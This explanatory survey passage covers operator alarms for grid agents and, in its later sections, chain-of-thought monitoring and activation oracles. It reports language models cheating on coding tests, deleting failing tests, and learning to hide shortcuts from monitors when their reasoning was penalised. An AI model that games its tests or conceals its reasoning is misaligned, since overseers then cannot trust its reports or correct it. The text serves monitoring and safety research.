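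They propose several other remedies for snap judgements:

- a prompt or a short delay that makes people stop and think before they accept an explanation
- a sentence that users can unfold to see the Q-values behind it
- training with examples in which the numbers are faulty or meaningless
- a plain statement of where the system's training differs from its present use

For instance, a loan officer could learn that the AI system a bank deployed in South Asia had been trained on North American data. The delivery robot's screen could show that the robot finished training before the kitchen opened. It could also display a question beside a δ of −5.5, such as "Could a dirty lens have produced this number?"

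Ehsan and colleagues did not test any of these proposals. They warn that people become less satisfied with a system that constantly makes them deliberate, so a designer can't attach a prompt to every number.

### Measuring the mismatch

Another approach is to find out what a person believes and correct that specific belief. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried this with 150 people who taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle similar to sudoku. In each of up to 25 lessons, the teacher showed the robot three tokens, which could differ in shape, colour and size. The robot followed fixed rules and didn't use reinforcement learning. For example, three blue tokens taught it "blue", and three different shapes taught it that shapes must differ.

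Teachers also typed what they were trying to teach, in at most ten words. The robot never saw this text. A language model matched the text to a list of concepts that the robot could learn. A program then compared the matches with what the robot had actually learned and computed a mismatch score:

mismatch = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned) / (concepts learned)

If the robot learns nothing, the score is 1. If a teacher wants to teach "large" but shows three small tokens, the robot learns "small" and the score is also 1. One group of 50 received feedback based on the score. A second group found out only whether the robot had learned something, and a third received neither.

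The formula does not match one of the paper's examples, in which a teacher intends to teach both different shapes and different colours, but the tokens have only two shapes, so the robot learns only about colours. Richter and colleagues give this lesson a score of 0.5. By their formula it should be 0, because the robot learned one concept and the teacher had intended it. To get 0.5, the program would have to divide by the number of concepts *intended*. This matters because the score should identify teachers who wrongly believe that the robot has understood something.

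Teachers with feedback on the mismatch scored 81% of the maximum, compared with 73% for those who knew only whether the robot had learned something and 68% for those without feedback. The lead over the group without feedback is clear, but the lead over the 73% group was only just significant in a one-sided test and would not have been significant in the usual two-sided test.

The teacher who showed three small tokens to teach "large" would have received positive feedback in the second group, because the robot did learn something. Feedback on the mismatch doesn't encourage people to repeat such mistakes, which plausibly explains the improvement.

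People who received the mismatch feedback taught the robot better but did not feel that they understood it better. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated themselves 2.06 on average for having a correct mental model of the robot, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. They were also the most frustrated and found the feedback least helpful. This may have been partly because the program averaged the mismatch score over all lessons so far, so a perfect fifth lesson after four complete failures still left the average at 0.8. The paper's summary nevertheless reports improved understanding, on the grounds that these teachers taught the robot more concepts over time.

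People did better here but felt worse, the reverse of what happened with the three robots, where they felt confident for no good reason. Both results are reasons to measure people's decisions directly instead of asking them how well they understand.

A reinforcement learning agent would need a different score because it learns gradually, rather than either learning a concept or failing to. When the delivery robot first encounters the crates, its Q-value for turning left changes only slightly, and nobody could say whether the robot has "learned" that the corridor is blocked. A designer could instead ask operators to predict the robot's next move. Someone who expects it to turn right after every blocked trip will be wrong seven times out of eight.

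Showing the operator the Q-values could then correct the mistake. After four blocked trips, the Q-value for turning left is about 8.1, and the screen could read: "Left 8.1 and falling, right 7. At this rate, the robot will change route after about four more blocked trips." The forecast holds only if the crates stay where they are and nothing else changes. But the message would let the operator see that the robot is learning and how slowly, and decide whether to wait or move the crates.

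## When should an agent interrupt its operator?

A message such as "Left 8.1 and falling, right 7" helps only if the operator is looking at the screen. Otherwise the robot has to alert the operator, and its designers have to decide when an alert is worth the interruption.

Suppose a call takes 3 minutes of the operator's time, and a robot that gets stuck without a call takes 30. If the operator can always prevent the problem, a call is worthwhile when the chance of getting stuck is above 10%, because at 10% the expected loss without a call is 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes. In practice, both times vary. People can also learn to ignore calls after false alarms, and an operator who hasn't heard from the robot for weeks may need far longer than 3 minutes to work out what is happening.

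Control-room operators already face a growing amount of information, and *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) treats too many alarms as a risk to how people and agents work together. But an agent that stays silent also causes problems. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) made the classic argument that automation leaves people to handle the rare cases it can't, while taking away the practice they would need. Marot and colleagues describe how operators of a very reliable system stop following events, and then don't know what or where the problem is when they have to step in.

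Both problems can come from the same automation. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) looks at trains that largely drive themselves while a driver supervises. An analysis of the Swedish railways found that drivers would face more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. In a Dutch simulation, the workload of traffic and network controllers went up, because information from the automated trains didn't fit their existing tools and procedures. (The Swedish result is a desk analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the simulation.)

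### Early enough to act

An alarm also has to leave the operator time to respond. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli et al., 2025) defines the *last time to decide* as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If the delivery robot's battery will run out in 20 minutes and fetching the robot takes 12, the last time to decide is 8 minutes from now. If the operator needs 3 minutes to understand the problem, the agent has to raise the alarm within 5 minutes.

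Bokhari and colleagues (2025) point out that traditional control systems don't tell grid operators how long they have to analyse an alarm and respond, so operators usually have to estimate this themselves.

An agent that interrupts earlier gives its operator more time but has to rely on a less certain forecast. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators at TenneT, the Dutch and German grid company, to think aloud in the control room. The operators' decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how reliable the forecast was. A day ahead, they have time to explore options but may be preparing for an overload that never happens, while in real time they can see the overload but have to act at once.

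### A competition with an attention budget

In 2021, Marot and colleagues built this trade-off into an AI agent competition with 100 participants. Earlier competitions in the series had scored agents only on how well they ran a simulated power grid. This one also scored them on warning an operator before they failed.

The grid was one third of a standard test network. Each of the 24 test scenarios lasted a week, in steps of five minutes. If a power line stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes, it disconnected automatically, which pushed more power onto other lines and could start a chain of failures. The agent could redirect power cheaply by switching connections at substations, or pay more to change power plants' output. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. A scenario ended in a blackout if any customer lost power.

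The agent could raise an alarm at any step, naming one of three regions, as long as it had enough *attention budget*. This number stood for the operator's available attention:

- after an alarm, the budget fell by 1
- at every other step, it rose by 1.5/288, or 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3

An agent with a full budget could therefore raise three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours for another.

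An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, with 35 minutes as the ideal. Marot and colleagues reasoned that an operator can't carry out a study in less than 10 minutes, and that a warning more than an hour ahead isn't selective enough. The alarm score for each scenario was:

| Outcome | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| No blackout | 100 |
| Blackout after a valid alarm for the right region | Up to 100, depending on timing |
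| Blackout after a valid alarm for the wrong region | Two thirds of that |
| Blackout without a valid alarm | −200 |

This made up 30% of an agent's final score, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%.

The paper's formula reduces the score in proportion to the distance from 35 minutes. An alarm 45 minutes ahead would then score 60 for the right region or 40 for the wrong one, but the published score for two such alarms is 56. All the published scores fit a gentler formula, in which m is the number of minutes before the blackout:

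score = 100 × [1 − ((35 − m) / 25)²] × (1 or ⅔)

With m = 45 and the wrong region, this gives 100 × 0.84 × ⅔ = 56.

The rules did not deduct points for false alarms, which only used up the alarm budget. When the budget was at its maximum of 3, even this mattered little, because the budget would have stopped growing anyway. But an agent could not do well by raising alarms at random. Each alarm covers a 50-minute range of possible blackout times, so 1.5 alarms a day cover at most 75 minutes out of 1,440, or about 5%.

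A blackout with a perfect alarm earned the same 100 points as no blackout. An agent in difficulty could in principle have improved its score by sending an alarm and then causing a blackout at the right time. Marot and colleagues looked for signs of this in the failures of the two best agents and found none.

### Good timing, wrong region

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios. They had seven of their eight failures in common.

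| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Share of time with a budget below 1 | 1.5% | 10% |
| Overall alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |

These results are far better than chance, but an operator would have found many of the alarms hard to use. Judging by the scores, eight of the nine valid alarms named the wrong region. In the seven failures without a valid alarm, the agents raised an alarm at the wrong time. Six of these alarms came 10 minutes before the blackout, just too late to count, often after the opponent had disconnected an important line. The other came 75 minutes before the blackout.

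Some of the good timing was luck. In two scenarios, both agents raised their last alarm 35 to 45 minutes before the blackout, which is close to the ideal. But they then had no budget left for another alarm, and Marot and colleagues think they would probably have raised one if they could.

One January scenario shows what can happen when an agent uses up its alarm budget too soon. The runner-up used its last alarm 75 minutes before its blackout, then made a long series of switches that did not prevent it. The winner got through the same period with four actions. It failed about four days later, but still had enough budget to give 20 minutes' notice.

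The winner ran the grid for about 132 days, so 0.63 alarms a day comes to roughly 83 alarms. There were only eight blackouts, so most of the alarms can't have come shortly before one. Some may still have been justified, because the agent could have come close to failing and then recovered. The score didn't distinguish these near misses from needless alarms.

### The same overload, two different agents

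Marot and colleagues then tested a simple rule that raises an alarm for the region with an overloaded line whenever another line is out of service. They combined the rule with two agents, one that never acted and a capable one that simulated many possible actions and chose the best. Neither agent completed any of the 24 month-long scenarios, so the rule had 24 failures to warn about with each agent.

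An improved rule also simulated what would happen if the opponent disconnected each line it could attack. The agent raised an alarm if the simulation predicted a large enough overload and the agent hadn't raised one recently.

| Alarm rule | Agent that does nothing | Capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Improved | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The alarms worked better for the agent that did nothing because its failures were easier to predict. Suppose one line is out of service and another is carrying 105% of its limit. If the agent does nothing, the overloaded line will probably disconnect within about 15 minutes, so the alarm is right. The capable agent may remove the overload with one switch, which makes the alarm unnecessary and leaves less budget for an overload that the agent can't fix.

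The grid is in the same state in both cases, so no rule based only on that state can give the right answer for both agents. Whether to raise an alarm has to depend on what the particular agent can still repair.

The winner's alarm did this to some extent. The agent searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none of them would relieve the overload. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another entry that raised an alarm when the agent could not solve an overload. The runner-up relied more on fixed rules, which reacted quickly to any overload and used up the agent's budget. It also had a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be at each moment, with a threshold of 70%. Combining the model with the rules improved the alarm score by a few points on validation scenarios.

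A general value function could provide the same information, because its prediction assumes a particular policy. For a grid agent, the signal could be 1 at a blackout and 0 otherwise, and the policy could be the agent's own. With five-minute steps, a discount of 0.86 would give the prediction a horizon of about 35 minutes. The prediction would be low for an overload that the agent usually fixes and high for one that it usually doesn't. But a good agent has few blackouts from which to learn this prediction.

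### Predicting an agent's failures

*Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna et al., 2024) analyzes almost 40,000 failures of three agents on a larger simulated grid. A group in which many lines had disconnected contained 56% of the failures of an agent that did nothing, but only 12% of the two capable agents' failures. About 60% of the capable agents' failures belonged to a group in which the connections at many substations had changed. This doesn't prove that the switching caused the failures, since the runs in this group also lasted longest. But an engineer who designed an alarm around the inactive agent's failures would be monitoring the wrong signs for most of the capable agents' failures.

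Lehna and colleagues trained a model made of many small decision trees to tell whether an agent would survive or was 25, 15 or 5 minutes from failure. It distinguished survival from failure in 87% of cases. The agent's identity was the 17th most important of the model's thousands of inputs, which supports the idea that the same grid readings can mean different things for different agents.

The model was most confident close to a failure, when an operator has little time to act. Five minutes before a failure, it gave the correct category an average probability of 81%. Twenty-five minutes before, it gave survival an average probability of 38%. The 87% figure doesn't mean that 87% of alarms would be right in a control room, because half of the cases in the data came from runs that were about to fail.

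Some failures give no useful warning. In 4,057 cases, the opponent disconnected one particular line, which guaranteed a blackout in less than 15 minutes. Even an immediate alarm would have been too late under the competition's rules. The agent would have had to warn the operator, before the attack, that it could not cope without this line.

Grid2Op, the simulator used for the competition, now also scores "alerts" about individual lines. After a blackout, it checks whether any lines were recently attacked and whether there were alerts about them. An operator could prepare for the loss of a named line without knowing when it will happen, so this kind of warning is more practical than a precise forecast of a random attack.

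### An operator made of one formula

No person received any of the competition's alarms. An attention budget stood in for the operator, and an alarm had no effect on the grid. The results therefore show how well agents could satisfy a scoring rule, but not whether the alarms would help anyone.

The formula also simplifies the idea behind it. Marot and colleagues describe a closeness between operator and agent, which they call "intimacy", that grows after a relevant warning, shrinks after an irrelevant one and drops sharply if the agent fails without warning when the operator could have paid attention. The attention budget left this out. Every alarm, true or false, reduced the budget by 1, and attention recovered at the same rate on a quiet night as during a crisis. The organizers also expected to adjust the 35-minute ideal. They concluded that the two best agents were good at raising alarms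 before failures but not yet trustworthy enough, partly because the agents didn't account enough for the limited budget.

Alarms would be harder to score with a real operator. If someone responds to a warning and prevents the blackout, the log will contain an alarm with no blackout after it, just as it would for a false alarm. To find out whether the agent needed help, engineers would have to replay the situation in a simulator without the operator's action, and this check becomes more important as the alarms prevent more blackouts.

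A system can also measure the operator's condition directly. AI4Europe's *AI4REALNET Human Assessment Module* describes software that estimates a person's stress and mental performance from an electrocardiogram, so that a system can adjust how much it does by itself. Its developers believe this could increase trust and acceptance. But an operator may be most stressed during an emergency, so a system that withholds alarms from stressed people could suppress the most important one.

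### From the competition to the control room

The module is part of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. The project also helped fund the work by Lehna and colleagues.

Its open-source platform for power grids, AINETUS, includes alarm functions. Bessa's February 2026 presentation, *AINETUS*, lists failure prediction, uncertainty estimates and a dashboard for explanations, and describes plans to combine the platform's components at the French grid operator RTE that April. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes a use case that involves alerting the operator when limited data prevent the AI from acting fully by itself. The software is still at an early stage. LF Energy, the foundation that hosts it, classes it as a "sandbox" project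 on its *AINETUS* page and lists smart alarm management as a planned use.

AI4REALNET has also prepared to test its systems with people. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, mentions 62 performance measures, 12 scenarios, and procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* plans two rounds of validation. In May 2026, the project's list of publications on CORDIS included these protocols but no report of results.

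The list did include one trial in a working control room. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions at TenneT with all eight senior operators who used it. GridOptions suggests ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours, using an optimization method rather than a reinforcement learning agent. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a company that runs a high-voltage grid.

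All eight operators completed the set tasks, though four needed some help. Their average trust score was 69 out of 100. Three operators also rated workload and usability, which scored 0 and 92 out of 100. These ratings are less impressive because the researchers had chosen two of the three operators for their excellent results on the tasks. The trial also included no cases where the tool gave poor advice, so it couldn't show whether operators would notice bad advice.

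GridOptions doesn't decide when to interrupt operators. They open it when they want to study the next day's grid, so the trial is evidence that they can use AI advice they have asked for. It didn't test whether they would welcome or act on an unrequested interruption from an agent.

Koster and colleagues propose a design in which an operator first works out a plan with the AI, then asks it to keep checking the plan against new forecasts and to raise an alert if conditions exceed the plan's limits. The operator would already know what the alert was about and would have chosen what was worth an interruption. These alerts can't cover problems nobody planned for, so an agent would still need its own alarm for those. The design is a prototype, and the version of GridOptions in use can only pass information to the operator and can't yet take such instructions.

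## Can an agent trained by reinforcement learning describe its own state in words?

An operator can understand the delivery robot's δ only after someone has turned it into a sentence, a vibration or an alarm. Language models seem to make that step unnecessary because they produce words. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many of them to work through a problem in writing before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the *chain of thought*, and a person supervising a coding agent can read it as a commentary on the agent's work.

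The learning problem has the same form as the robot's. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward often comes only at the end, for example when a program passes its tests.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models about to cheat on a coding task often wrote about it openly in their reasoning, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second language model could flag them. This is useful because nobody can realistically check 10,000 lines of code by hand. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) adds that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

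A language model's reasoning text is informative partly because the model uses it to reach its answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a model that can't solve a problem in one go has to write down intermediate results, where a reader can see them. But the model composes this text rather than copying it straight from the learning rule, as a template does with δ, and training changes the text whenever a different text earns more reward.

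### What the training numbers hide

The engineers who train such a model also watch numbers:

| Number | What it measures | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | How well the model's answers score | Whether the model solved the task or exploited a flaw in the scoring |
| Value-model error | How far the reward differs from a second network's prediction | A cheat that works every time |
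| Drift from the starting model | How much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed | A rare but serious change |

Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 otherwise. It could get the reward by solving the task or by writing a program that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. If the average reward rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the engineer can't tell from that number which method the agent has learned.

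The value-model error is a form of δ. It is large and positive the first few times the cheat works, because the value model didn't predict a pass. By the time the agent cheats regularly, the value model has learned to predict a pass when it does, so the error disappears.

Some methods, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), have no value model. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. If three of eight answers pass, the average is 0.375 and each passing answer is 0.625 above it. If all eight pass by cheating, each difference is zero, so nothing about them looks unusual.

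Engineers usually measure drift as the average of ln(p / p₀), where p and p₀ are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the same output. Suppose 1 task in 100 gives the model an opportunity to delete a failing test, and training raises how often it does so from 1% to 99%. This adds about 4.5 to the drift on those tasks, but only 0.045 to the average over all tasks. If every answer is 200 tokens long, a harmless change of style that adds 0.01 per token adds 2 to that average, more than 40 times as much.

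### A penalty that reached the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026). Developers may be tempted to penalize mentions of shortcuts deliberately, since the numbers leave out so much.

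| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of cheating in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% figure is a count of words. Signs of cheating rose by a quarter, but an engineer who tracked only the model's vocabulary would have concluded that open discussion of shortcuts, and perhaps their use, had fallen by more than half.

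If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this access to the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But this is only one small run, and counting terms can miss shortcuts that the model describes in other words.

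### Why the words changed more than the behaviour

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose honest work passes the tests 40% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.8:

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 |

The penalty makes honest work score higher than an openly discussed shortcut, as its designers would want, but an unmentioned shortcut scores higher than either. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model already tries, and in Google's run the model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned from the start. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training makes higher-scoring text more likely.

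The same thing would happen to the delivery robot if it learned which status messages to display and lost a point for each one that reported a bad forecast. It couldn't move the crates, but it could learn to display "All is well" while δ is −5.5. The message would then depend on the penalty as well as on δ, so it would no longer be a faithful explanation. An operator couldn't tell whether a reassuring message meant that the corridor was clear or that the robot had learned to avoid the penalty.

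OpenAI had reported a similar result in March 2025, when it found that penalizing "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent. It recommended against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning. If the raw text is unsuitable for users, a separate model can summarize it, although users then depend on the summary as well. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Google's commitment to avoid training directly against its monitors.

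Not every reward on reasoning has this effect. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, whatever that output is. They measure this by *mutual information*, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. Suppose half of a model's answers are unsafe, so a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether an answer is safe. If the reader can predict this from the reasoning with 90% accuracy, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has provided about 0.53 bits of information.

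Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, one of them through training against a monitor, and it helped in all three. In models without this problem, it made unsafe answers easier to predict. But text can predict an answer without explaining it, as when the robot announced "I will stand still" before standing still but gave no reason.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that training on tasks with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor even without a reward for monitorability. Together with Google's accident, this suggests that the details of the reward matter more than whether developers use reinforcement learning.

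### How much the reasoning still reveals

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading laboratories, called written reasoning a promising but possibly fragile way to monitor AI systems, and the evidence since then supports the worry about fragility.

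OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two abilities that can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. One is solving problems without writing the steps down, which improves with some changes to the model's architecture and as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. The other is altering the written reasoning on request, which reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence that better text prediction is associated with more unwritten reasoning. This is a problem for developers, because improving text prediction is one of the main ways they make models more capable.

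Models' ability to control their reasoning has changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI described low scores on this ability as good news. But Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking altered its reasoning as instructed only 1.7% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Cheng points out that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher still, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test didn't exist yet.

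Being able to alter its reasoning is not evidence that a model does so unprompted. According to Инк, a Russian business magazine, OpenAI's researchers found that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is readable by default and that hiding it worsens the model's performance on hard tasks. That fits the idea that a model has to work through hard enough problems in writing, but fewer problems require this as models improve.

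*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used UK AISI's tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make models monitorable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that no other monitoring method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

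More reasoning doesn't always help the reader either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked logs of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of logs or a reason for the difference, and the UK institute warns that related models may share blind spots. The reasoning may have supplied plausible excuses for actions that looked suspicious by themselves. A human operator could make the same mistake, and so may do better to judge the actions before reading the reasoning.

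### Asking a second model to read the activations

Engineers can also bypass the model's own account and look at its *activations*, the numbers its network computes as it processes each token. There are far too many to read directly, so LatentQA (2024) trains a language model to answer questions about them in plain English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this to arbitrary questions by training on more, and more varied, data.

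To train an oracle, engineers:

1. run the model they want to study on some text and save its activations
2. insert these into the oracle's prompt, at positions where words would normally go
3. ask a question whose answer they know, and train the oracle to give that answer

The oracle is usually a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trainable weights.

The third step is the difficult one, because nobody has known correct answers to questions about a network's internal state. Engineers therefore use questions that they can answer in some other way. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), 37.5% of the training data is about the model's user, 37.5% is about predicting the surrounding text, 20% is about predicting the model's response, and 5% is about the next step of its reasoning. An engineer who then asks about the model's intentions is hoping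 that the skill carries over to that question.

Researchers can test an oracle by asking about something that the activations contain and the prompt doesn't. *Activation Oracles* does this with models that learned the information through extra training, which the oracles had never encountered. Without such a test, a good score may mean very little. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, warn of "text inversion", in which an oracle reconstructs the text from the activations and answers from that. If the text mentions crates, the oracle can say that the model expects a delay without having found that expectation in the activations.

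Bauer and colleagues also list invented answers and vagueness among the main problems. Their improved training made oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a safety study in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check, and notes that the answers don't indicate how certain they are. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep an answer only if the oracle gives it most of the time, which removes random inventions but not ones the oracle repeats consistently.

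An oracle can also miss a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles in which further training created blind spots for particular concepts. An operator therefore cannot rule out a problem just because the oracle does not report one.

The order of the options in a question can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examined whether a model represented its situation as a test when it hadn't written so. The researchers asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in "evaluation or in deployment", then swapped the two options and averaged the results. Suppose the oracle favours "deployment" by 1.5 points when that option comes last, and "evaluation" by 1.5 points when the order is reversed. The average is zero, so the oracle has responded only to the order, but an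 engineer who asked once would have reported that the model held a belief.

The system in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) is designed to reduce invented content. It avoids this particular problem because it describes an activation without taking a question as input.

### Scoring a description by rebuilding the activation

A *natural language autoencoder* doesn't need an answer key. As *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, it has two parts. A *verbalizer* receives an activation z and writes a description, and a *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The reward depends on how closely the rebuilt activation ẑ matches the original:

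reward = −2 × (1 − cos(z, ẑ))

If the two activations point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and the reward is 0. A cosine of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.2, and a cosine of 0, which means the activations are unrelated, gives −2. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains the verbalizer with GRPO in groups of eight, so descriptions that allow a better reconstruction than the rest of their group become more likely.

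This is reinforcement learning on a report, as in Google's accident, but the description is rewarded for preserving information about the activation, not for being reassuring.

The descriptions do contain information that is hard to get in other ways. In the same paper, researchers took English essays by people with nine different native languages and asked Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to identify the writer's native language and other hidden attributes. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the request they tried, the model did better reading descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than reading the text itself.

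However, the reward applies to a description as a whole and not to each claim in it. Suppose a description mentions a robot, a blocked corridor and rain. If the reconstructor has learned to ignore the weather, inventing the rain does not lower the reward. The training also starts from text that sounds plausible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that both parts first learn from summaries that Anthropic's model Claude wrote of the preceding text, because training was unstable without this step. As the paper's title suggests, a description may also be specific enough to identify an activation and still not explain what the model does with it.

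*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) therefore tests how well someone can make predictions from a description without seeing the source text, and separately checks each claim against that text. Both checks are necessary because a useful description can still include invented claims. However, a claim that the text doesn't support could still be true. For example, a description might name the native language of an essay's writer when the essay never states it, and only an independent record can show whether the description is correct.

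### Does a model know its own state?

If a model could report its own state reliably, nobody would need a second model to read its activations. A report counts as self-knowledge only if it depends on the state it describes. The clearest evidence is about confidence, because researchers can compare the confidence a model reports with how often its answers are correct.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* summarizes mixed results on whether models can accurately report their confidence. Work from 2022 found that large models give well-calibrated probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions, so options given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Other work from that year trained models to express calibrated confidence in words. Without such training, the confidence models write down is usually too high. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues found that a weighted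 sum of a model's activations could predict whether its answer was correct, while its written confidence gave almost no information about this.

These results are compatible. The multiple-choice probabilities are diagnostics that a program can read without the model describing anything. The model contains the information, but by default little of it appears in its verbal descriptions. The native-language test is consistent with this, since the model's activations contained information about the writer that its direct answers often missed.

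Models also leave out influences on their answers. Exame describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The omissions don't show whether the models lacked access to the influence or had access but didn't report it. Zaman and Srivastava have since argued that this test is too strict, because a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. By other measures, more than half of the explanations that the test counted as unfaithful were faithful for some models.

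Even an accurate report may not come from self-knowledge. A model that writes "I may be wrong about this" before a long multiplication could be repeating claims about language models and arithmetic from its training text. A stricter test is to change the model's activations while keeping the prompt fixed, then check whether the report changes too. This is the same test of faithfulness used for an external explainer, applied to the agent's own reports.

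When an operator asks a coding agent how sure it is, the agent will answer fluently whether or not the answer reflects its internal state. Unless someone has trained the agent to state its confidence and checked those statements against results, the operator can get a better estimate from a small program that reads the agent's activations and that engineers have checked against results.
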